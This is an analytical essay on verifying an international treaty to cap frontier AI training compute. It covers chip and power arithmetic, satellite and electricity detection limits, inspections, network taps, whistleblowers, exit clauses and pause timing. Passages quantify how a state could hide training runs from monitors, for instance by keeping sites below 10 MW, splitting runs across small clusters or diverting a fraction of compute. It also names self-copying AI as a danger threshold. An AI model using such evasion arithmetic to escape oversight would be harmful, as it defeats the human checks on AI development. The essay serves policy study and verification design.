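These limits are strict. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the cap low to allow for better algorithms, and call their numbers guesses. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four include a cap, and those caps range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of 1,000.

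Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would run the agreement through a council on which each has a veto. Inspectors from both countries would have to give written approval for every training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, after checking that it used only permitted methods. Either government could therefore hold up fairly small commercial projects in the other country. The draft allows exemptions for uses such as medicine.

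### Why computing is the usual target

Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so Scher and colleagues propose limiting the computation used in training, which inspectors can measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no comparable way to detect harmful behaviour in advance. Counting chips and operations is a physical measurement, though a less direct one than measuring explosive yield, which the Threshold Test Ban Treaty capped.

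The supply of chips is also unusually concentrated. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory that goes with them. Inspectors at a small number of factories could therefore record most new AI chips as they were made. China is building its own supply chain, so its factories would need inspectors too.

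### How many chips a run needs

The number of chips needed for a training run is

*N* = *C* / (*s* × *u* × *t*)

*C* is the training compute, *s* is the number of operations a chip can do per second, *u* is the share of that speed the run uses, and *t* is the length of the run in seconds.

Suppose each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a training run uses 40% of that for 90 days. One chip then contributes about 3.1×10²¹ FLOP. A run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP needs about 161,000 chips. If each chip draws 1.4 kW, including cooling and other equipment, the run needs 225 MW, as much power as a small city. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only about 320 chips and 0.45 MW. A developer that took a year could do the larger run with about 40,000 chips and 55 MW.

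Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. The last two columns below show how much computing an equally capable model would need after two years at that rate.

| Training run | Chips now | Power now | Chips after two years | Power after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 0.45 MW | 36 | 0.05 MW |
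| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 360 | 0.5 MW |
| 5×10²⁶ FLOP | 161,000 | 225 MW | 18,000 | 25 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 322,000 | 450 MW | 36,000 | 50 MW |

If a treaty kept its cap at 5×10²⁶ FLOP for those two years, a developer could then legally train a model that would take 4.5×10²⁷ FLOP today. Negotiators could lower the cap every year, but progress is not always steady. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2.

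### What satellites and power meters could find

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s, if nobody is trying to hide them. A data centre that size needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a fairly small building. At 1 MW, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. A cluster of 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones.

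Satellites could find the 225 MW site needed for a run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP, and probably the 25 MW site needed to train an equally capable model two years later. After a third year of the same progress, such a model would need only about 6,000 chips and 8 MW. A cap that inspectors could check by satellite when governments signed the treaty might therefore become too hard to check this way within about three years. The draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is already well below what satellites can detect. The world has an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, so even with a complete map, inspectors would have thousands of sites to consider.

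The 10 MW figure comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But a government could hide a site, and Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could then rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

Electricity records have similar limits. AI clusters use a lot of power around the clock, but so do smelters and cryptocurrency mines. The United States has at least 137 such mines, some drawing up to 500 MW. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that governments could already use power data for rough detection. But the data alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and nobody has published a false-alarm rate.

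### Layers of checking

Because each method has gaps, most proposals combine several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by researchers mostly at the think tank RAND, describes six layers that would be largely independent. Three use technology in or near the chips, and three rely on people. The table groups these with inventories and inspections, which other proposals add.

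| Method | What it could show | State of preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | Who has the chips, and where | Sales records exist, but they leave gaps |
| Data-centre inspections | Whether declared chips are present, or switched off | Possible now, if governments grant access |
| Records made by hardware | What the chips did | Designs and early prototypes; estimates range from months for weak versions to five years for strong ones |
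| Re-running samples of work | Whether the records are true | One small pilot under way; also needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden sites and secret runs | Available now, but nobody knows how well they would work |

#### Counting the chips

Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If those chips were as fast as the ones in the example, they could do six training runs of 5×10²⁶ FLOP at once. Most of the missing chips probably belong to ordinary companies that nobody has identified, but an inspector could not assume that.

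Smuggling makes chips harder to count. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes smuggling as large enough to undermine American export controls. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for about 300 simultaneous training runs at the draft treaty's cap.

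The draft treaty gives countries 120 days to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and move it into a declared facility. That looks optimistic, since under a schedule in the draft's appendix, the smallest of these groups would take until the second year.

Timing a chip's replies to a server at a known location could also help to prove where the chip is. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,500 kilometres of the server. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the reply from somewhere else.

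#### Inspecting the data centres

Inspectors could start work without any new technology. They could count the chips in a declared data centre, install cameras and check that nothing was removed. They could also confirm that the chips were switched off, which is much easier than finding out what running chips are doing. The draft treaty requires the operator to switch off chips whenever inspectors cannot verify what the chips are being used for.

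That fallback is reliable, but it also stops all civilian use of those chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between chips instead. During training, chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a finished model mostly sends and receives text. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the rest of the data centre. The chips could still run finished models for customers, but could not efficiently take part in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

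Undeclared sites are a bigger problem. The draft treaty allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the council must approve each inspection unanimously, and its founding members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an accused country has no such veto.

#### Recording the work and repeating some of it

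If chips are to keep running, inspectors need trustworthy records of what the chips did. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device called a network tap on every cable that carries information in or out of a cluster. The tap computes a short code from the data, called a hash, which serves as a fingerprint like those proposed for finished models.

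The inspectors would receive the codes while the operator kept the data. Later, inspectors would choose some of the work and require the operator to send the original data for it to a secure facility, which would confirm that the data matched the codes and test whether the work had followed the rules. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a related system for existing data centres, in which several different computers would repeat the chosen calculations in case one had been rigged.

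Suppose the operator of the 161,000-chip data centre in the earlier example secretly diverts 1% of its computing to a training run for 90 days. The run would use 5×10²⁴ FLOP, five times the draft treaty's cap. If inspectors re-ran 300 randomly chosen pieces of the data centre's work, they would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one from the secret run. A run at the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would take only 0.2% of the computing, and inspectors would need about 1,500 samples for the same chance. A low cap therefore requires very precise accounting at large sites. With the 6% error that Dean and Larsen hoped to achieve in their scheme for auditing companies' computing, the operator could hide 30 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in the same 90 days.

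These systems are at an early stage. Cankaya and colleagues call their design schematic, and it doesn't address undeclared clusters. The engineering firm Amodo describes a pilot in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. It is building network taps and a system for repeating calculations on one rack of Nvidia chips.

Estimates of the time needed to develop these checks depend on how determined a cheat they must withstand. Scher and Thiergart judged in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one kind of secure add-on device in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. Scher and colleagues later cited an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop features inside the chip that could withstand a government cheating in secret, or months for weaker versions. They knew of no significant progress since that estimate. *Verification for International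 AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, estimated that countries could verify AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

That effort has been small so far. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, reported on 1 December that the technical tools were not yet ready to deploy. If governments agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would mainly let them switch the data centres back on.

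#### Informants and intelligence agencies

Employees can reveal things that no instrument would detect, such as a secret data centre or a false record. The draft treaty would cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent people from reporting violations and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes nearly ready to use, but say their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

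Suppose everyone who knows about a secret run has an independent 1% chance of reporting it each year. With 200 people involved, the chance that at least one reports it in a given year is about 87%. With ten people, it is about 10%. Informants are therefore less likely to expose the small runs that satellites also miss.

Even a very large secret can last for years in a closed society, as the Soviet biological weapons programme did.

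### Who would inspect

Researchers using Uppsala University's treaty database examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, reports that in treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. In treaties with more members, an international body supplied the inspectors 47% of the time. A hundred countries would struggle to arrange visits among themselves the way two can, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

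International bodies also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries inspecting each other did. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose a verification system for AI centred on continuous monitoring. A new organisation would collect data on power use, chip exports and cloud computing, along with voluntary reports from companies. Its inspectors would make routine visits, investigate anything unusual and carry out inspections requested by members.

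The data show how governments have organised inspections, but not which arrangements detected more violations. Remote monitoring may also be common in international bodies because they monitor reactors and seismic activity, which are easier to track with permanent instruments than mobile missiles are.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also want suspicious computing activity to trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. This would avoid the reluctance that has kept members of the Chemical Weapons Convention from ever requesting one. But it would work only if false alarms were rare. Nobody knows how common they are with power data, and cryptocurrency mines might cause many of them.

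Hiring would also be difficult, because international inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### How better monitoring could make agreement harder

Daley argues that better monitoring can make a treaty harder to reach, because the analysis that detects a prohibited run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking records. Reports of when chips were in use might reveal how often a company runs experiments. Outages might show how reliable a country's computing would be in a crisis. A rival could also store the records and analyse them years later with better AI.

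A country that fears spying will hand over less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. The treaty's opponents there can then cite the uncertainty to demand stricter checks, but these require more access, which increases the fear of spying.

Daley's argument is mostly theoretical, but it is consistent with Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security. In the invented example of two rivals deciding whether to race, a deal was possible when inspection exposed secrets worth 1.5 times the detection rate, but impossible when they were worth 2.5 times. If new software made each inspection 20% better at catching cheats but doubled the value of the secrets exposed, those secrets would go from 1.5 to 2.5 times the detection rate, and the deal would fail. If the software instead doubled the detection rate and increased the value of the exposed secrets by only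 20%, they would be worth 0.9 times the detection rate, and a deal would be possible at any detection rate above 1/2. Better monitoring can therefore make a deal easier or harder to reach, depending on whether it increases detection by a larger proportion than it increases the value of the secrets exposed.

Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means designing the system to separate evidence of compliance from everything else. The inspected country should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. The hashes that network taps produce partly achieve this. Lawfare describes another method, in which one country runs agreed code on its private data and the other can verify the result without seeing the data. Daley cautions that researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information only in a few narrow tasks, and that nobody has shown this can be done across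 a whole treaty against a determined government.

Daley also wants both sides to test claims about possible cheating before they become excuses for blocking a treaty. The sides would agree in advance what kind of cheating to test for, disclose who paid for the tests, have others repeat them, and report how uncertain the results were. A panel that both governments trusted could handle the sensitive tests and publish only its conclusions. This might have helped in the test-ban debates, where opponents of a ban could assume the most favourable conditions for muffling an explosion.

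The draft treaty does little to meet the demand for filtering, because its technical body must pass everything it learns to the American and Chinese governments. Each country would therefore give its rival a list of its most important data centres, updated every 90 days. The treaty also lets countries sabotage or bomb data centres as a last resort if they have credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues consider it an advantage that concentrated chips are easier to disable, because this would deter violations. But the same threat could make countries refuse the transparency the treaty requires, as Coe and Vaynman's model predicts.

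### Training spread across many sites

A developer can split a training run across several buildings if the clusters can exchange data efficiently enough, and each cluster will then look less suspicious. Twenty groups of 16 chips, for example, have the 320 chips needed to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. Each group would be small enough to stay outside a declared facility under the draft treaty.

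The draft forbids linking small groups of chips in this way, and it counts chips that work together as one group wherever they are. Inspectors would still have to discover the link. Slow connections between sites make this kind of training less efficient, but researchers are improving it. The draft would therefore ban research on distributed training methods that could escape monitoring. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors should concentrate on tracking chips from the factory onwards, because that works wherever the chips end up. Tracking would not help with chips sold before it began, unless inspectors could find those too.

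### Gains made after training

A model can also improve after its main training run. Developers can train it further with reinforcement learning, let it reason for longer before answering, or find better ways to prompt it. The draft treaty's cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training covers only the first of these. Daley accepts that computing power is therefore a temporary measure of danger and that governments would have to change what they monitor as the technology changes.

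The draft tries to slow such gains by banning research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this monitoring plausible, but they admit that a small team with ordinary computers could escape notice. Many people would also object to governments monitoring scientists, and a ban on efficient training methods could prohibit a lot of useful work.

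The draft's other weakness is its age. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was not obvious that existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by running. They added that if models could ever substantially automate AI research, a treaty would have to control how people used them as well as how they trained them. METR estimates that AI has probably caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that models are close to that point and may already have passed it. Inspectors would then have to distinguish a model doing prohibited research from the same model writing ordinary software on the same chips. Scher and colleagues warned that such monitoring would become harder, and perhaps impossible, the longer capabilities advanced before a treaty.

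## What a limit would leave permitted, and when it would end

A lower cap on training compute restricts more harmless work. Suppose a hospital trains a model to find early tumours in chest scans, using 64 chips for ten days. With the chips from the earlier training examples, the run would take about 2.2×10²² FLOP. Suppose also that a drug company uses a general-purpose model to suggest molecules and plan experiments. Negotiators could protect such work in several ways, separately or together.

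### A hospital and a drug company under four rules

If the only rule were a cap at 10²⁶ FLOP, the hospital would use about 4,500 times less compute than the cap allows and would never be inspected. The drug company could keep today's general-purpose model, but would lose whatever a much larger one might have discovered. A high cap costs little to run because it affects few organisations. It would miss dangerous models that stay under it because developers train them with better algorithms or improve them after the main training run. It would also block some harmless projects, such as a huge model trained only on weather records.

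A lower cap needs exemptions, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes some. Training above 10²² FLOP would normally need approval, but the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety tests and anything else its director-general considers safe. The United States or China could veto these exceptions. An exempt project could exceed the main cap of 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. The draft also permits research on specific applications, including diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. Companies could keep running existing models in monitored data centres.

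The hospital's run is just above 10²² FLOP, so it would need approval or an exception. Under the ordinary procedure, the hospital would have to give inspectors supervised access to all its training code and data, including its patients' scans. Inspectors could not take data away, and the site would log who had seen it. The 64 chips would have to be kept in a declared facility, though the hospital could still own them and use them remotely. The hospital could avoid these requirements by using 16 chips and less than half as much computing, but the model might be worse.

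The drug company could keep its current model, but the draft bans research into more efficient AI chips, so the cost of running the model would fall more slowly. Exemptions also encourage developers to pass off restricted models as exempt ones, and somebody has to decide whether a chemistry model trained on millions of scientific papers still counts as specialised. A model that predicts which molecules are toxic, so that chemists can avoid them, can also help someone find a poison.

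A ban on particular uses would leave the technology itself legal, as the general purpose criterion does for chemicals, so the hospital would have no forms to fill in. But a ban on uses does little to stop an attacker who already has a capable model. Governments could instead ban certain capabilities. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, gives as examples AI that can copy itself without help, do a large share of today's mental work, or carry out cyberattacks at a certain level. The drug company could then use any model that passed the tests, although a model good enough at biology to be useful might fail them. Finke thinks such a limit might never need loosening, because it targets the danger directly. But nobody has yet defined thresholds that developers couldn't game, and evaluators can test a model only after someone has built it.

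Governments could also offer access to AI in return for restraint, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does with nuclear energy. Under the draft treaty, members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but sellers would normally have to refuse outsiders. The rules for chipmaking machines are stricter, because chips last only a few years but a factory could supply a country long after it left the treaty. Membership might let a hospital in a poor country run diagnostic AI that it otherwise could not. If its government stayed out, the hospital would lose access to new chips, and patients would suffer for their government's decision. Scher and colleagues say members could go further and refuse to rent chips or models to outsiders. The offer also gives countries that already make or control the best chips little reason to accept restraint.

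### What delay would cost

Few estimates exist of the benefits that a limit would delay, and they depend heavily on their assumptions. Finke assumes that governments expect unrestricted AI to raise economic growth substantially and for a long time, but gives no figure. If, for example, AI would add one percentage point to yearly growth and a limit postponed this by five years, output in every later year would be about 5% lower than without the limit. A limit that spared existing models would reduce output less, since some of the growth would come from putting those models to use.

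The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts years of life instead. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, because without far better medicine everyone alive today will die anyway. Suppose the average person has 40 years left, and superintelligence would raise that to 1,400. In the simplest version of the model, launching it then gives people more years on average if the chance that it kills everyone is below

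1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

Other versions account for safety progress during a delay. Under many assumptions, the best course in these versions is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

The 97% figure depends on the assumption that superintelligence would deliver those very long lives. The calculation also includes only people alive today, so it gives no weight to the loss of all future generations. The same arithmetic would justify killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept. In *full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for rushing "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

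*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) offers another model, which estimates how much a delay would improve safety. In its main scenario, a one-month pause at the start of a rapid advance in AI lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.117, which would raise a 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 56%. If developers moved their research computing into safety work during the pause, the chance would rise to about 65%. A pause helps less the later it begins, and from month 15.9 an ordinary pause does harm. By then the current model is already dangerous, so pausing prolongs the exposure, and there is little later risk left for new safety knowledge to reduce. The exact month depends on an invented scenario, but the reasoning is a problem for any plan to race now and pause near the end.

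### Amodei and the case for waiting

Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and believes developers can build AI safely. He argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, and so is not fixed. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

Tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Scher and colleagues agree that proof of safety should come first. They consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. They concede part of Amodei's point about feasibility, saying that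 the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

When the evidence is unclear, Amodei's rule lets development continue, while the signatories' rule stops it. Outsiders would find it hard to rely on Amodei's promise to stop, because Anthropic would judge its own safety while having a financial interest in the answer. The signatories' rule also needs a judge, because a temporary ban could become permanent by default if nobody is responsible for deciding when scientists have reached a consensus.

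### How would a limit end?

Finke looked for a model in earlier treaties, from the Washington naval treaty of 1922 to the Paris climate agreement, and found none with a condition for ending the treaty once it had succeeded. They mostly set out how a member may leave when the goal has not been met. That makes sense for a ban on germ weapons, which nobody expects to become safe. A limit on AI is different if its purpose is to give safety research more time.

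Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting their limits, including a monitored global AI project and a record of several years in which researchers solved alignment problems. But their proposed treaty has no end date.

Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, in order of importance: accuracy, how much freedom they leave governments, verifiability and precedent. An accurate condition is met only when the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to manipulate it. A condition is verifiable if everyone can tell whether it has been met, and it has precedent if earlier treaties have used it successfully.

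| Condition for loosening or ending the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Governments' freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Progress in safety, judged by experts or tests | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
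| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |

A fixed term is simple, but AI may be no safer when the term ends. A withdrawal clause can end a limit while the danger is still growing. As Helfer explains in *Terminating Treaties*, arms control agreements often require a departing country to give its reasons, but generally let it decide whether events are extraordinary enough to justify leaving. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave a treaty limiting missile defences, arguing that the treaty hindered protection against terrorists and rogue states.

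Finke's rating for the absence of incidents looks too high. If a limit keeps the most dangerous models from existing, a few years without incidents show little about what would happen if the limit were lifted. Somebody who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an incident on purpose.

Safety progress is closer to what governments want to know. They could ask a council of experts whether the risk of catastrophe over the next 25 years would be substantially lower with the limit than without it. Or they could set narrower tasks, such as proving mathematically that a system can't produce certain harmful outputs, or explaining its outputs through a complete list of the concepts it uses. Finke describes a practical test in which well-paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test questions, but when the developers opened the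 challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Governments that relied on the first result might have loosened the limit too early.

### The four-month notice period

Finke recommends letting a member leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice. This number is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement gets enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. Members would want to be free of the limit before that country caught up. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt data centre is 12 months, but one company finished a frontier facility in about four months.

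Four months' notice of withdrawal is fairly ordinary for an arms treaty. New START and the Biological Weapons Convention required three months, and START required six. Finke instead compares it with the 86 agreements studied in *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010), where four months is at the 28th percentile, so roughly seven in ten require longer notice. Helfer reports that 12 and 6 months are the most common periods. But *Exit, No Exit* samples treaties of all kinds, most of them between two countries, and more than half of the security agreements in its sample had no exit clause, so arms treaties are a better comparison.

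A longer notice period for withdrawal should discourage countries from leaving suddenly to gain an advantage, according to *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020). A departing country must normally follow the treaty's rules until the notice period ends. A long exit process can also outlast the government that started it. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but under its rules the exit took effect only in November 2020. President Biden rejoined, so the country was out for 107 days.

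The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires a country to give 12 months' notice before leaving and, during that time, to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. That would prevent a quick breakout if the country obeyed. A government that considered its chips vital might refuse to join on those terms, or leave without giving notice.

Finke's four-month notice period suits a threat from outside the agreement better than a member that leaves in order to race. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two rivals that pause together while computing power keeps growing. The one behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months after two years of compliance. With four months' notice, the leader would then have almost ten months' warning before its rival caught up, provided the rival did not start early in secret.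 Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

### Testing the five-year plan

Finke recommends a five-year limit. Members would start by creating an organisation to work out the conditions for loosening it. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If members could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. The precedent is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed countries to research and led to binding cuts in the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke would instead impose the restrictions first, because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion did.

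The members would decide, so the new organisation could not loosen the limit by itself. Finke assumes the members would be China and the NATO countries, 33 governments in total. If extending the limit required all of them to agree, any government that wanted to race could end the limit by refusing. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the limit continues unless the United States and China both agree to change it, so either could keep it in place even after the danger had passed. Finke suggests a smaller group of members could decide instead, but does not say which members.

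Five years may also be too long to wait for the first decision. In the main scenario of *Agreements Have a Clock*, the latest review date the agreement can support is 18.9 months after the pause begins, or 25.5 months if both sides also do matching safety research. These dates depend on assumptions about the cost of monitoring and the speed of AI progress, but doubling the length of the rapid advance in the model moves them only to 19.1 and 31.7 months. But an earlier review would leave the new organisation less time to develop tests that rivals could accept.

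Experts would probably still disagree. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperformed people at every task; the rest saw a lower chance or gave no such estimate. A limit might be set to end when a nine-member panel's median estimate of that chance falls below 5%. If four members say 1% and five say 10%, the limit stays. Replacing one of the five with someone who says 1% would end it, although nothing about AI had changed. Governments would therefore fight over appointments. Narrower technical tests would reduce that problem, but members would still have to agree beforehand that passing them was enough to end the limit.

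Investors would also act before the decision. Finke warns that developers who expect the limit to end could use the last months to prepare. Suppose building a data centre early costs a company an extra $10 billion, and being first after expiry is worth $40 billion. Building early is then profitable on average if the chance of expiry is above one in four, even though renewal may be much more likely. Since a very large site can take a year to build, companies could start building in the fourth year, and those that had spent the money would have a strong reason to lobby against renewal. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, a company with 161,000 chips could start a run 500 times larger the day after the limit ended.

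Governments could restrict the preparations too, and the draft treaty lets them cap yearly chip production, but they would then have more to enforce. They could also raise the limit gradually, as Finke envisages. If it tripled every year from 10²⁴ FLOP, a run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP would become legal only after six years, and companies would gain much less by being ready on the first day. But Finke's plan doesn't guarantee a gradual increase, because the whole limit could end at once if the members fail to agree.
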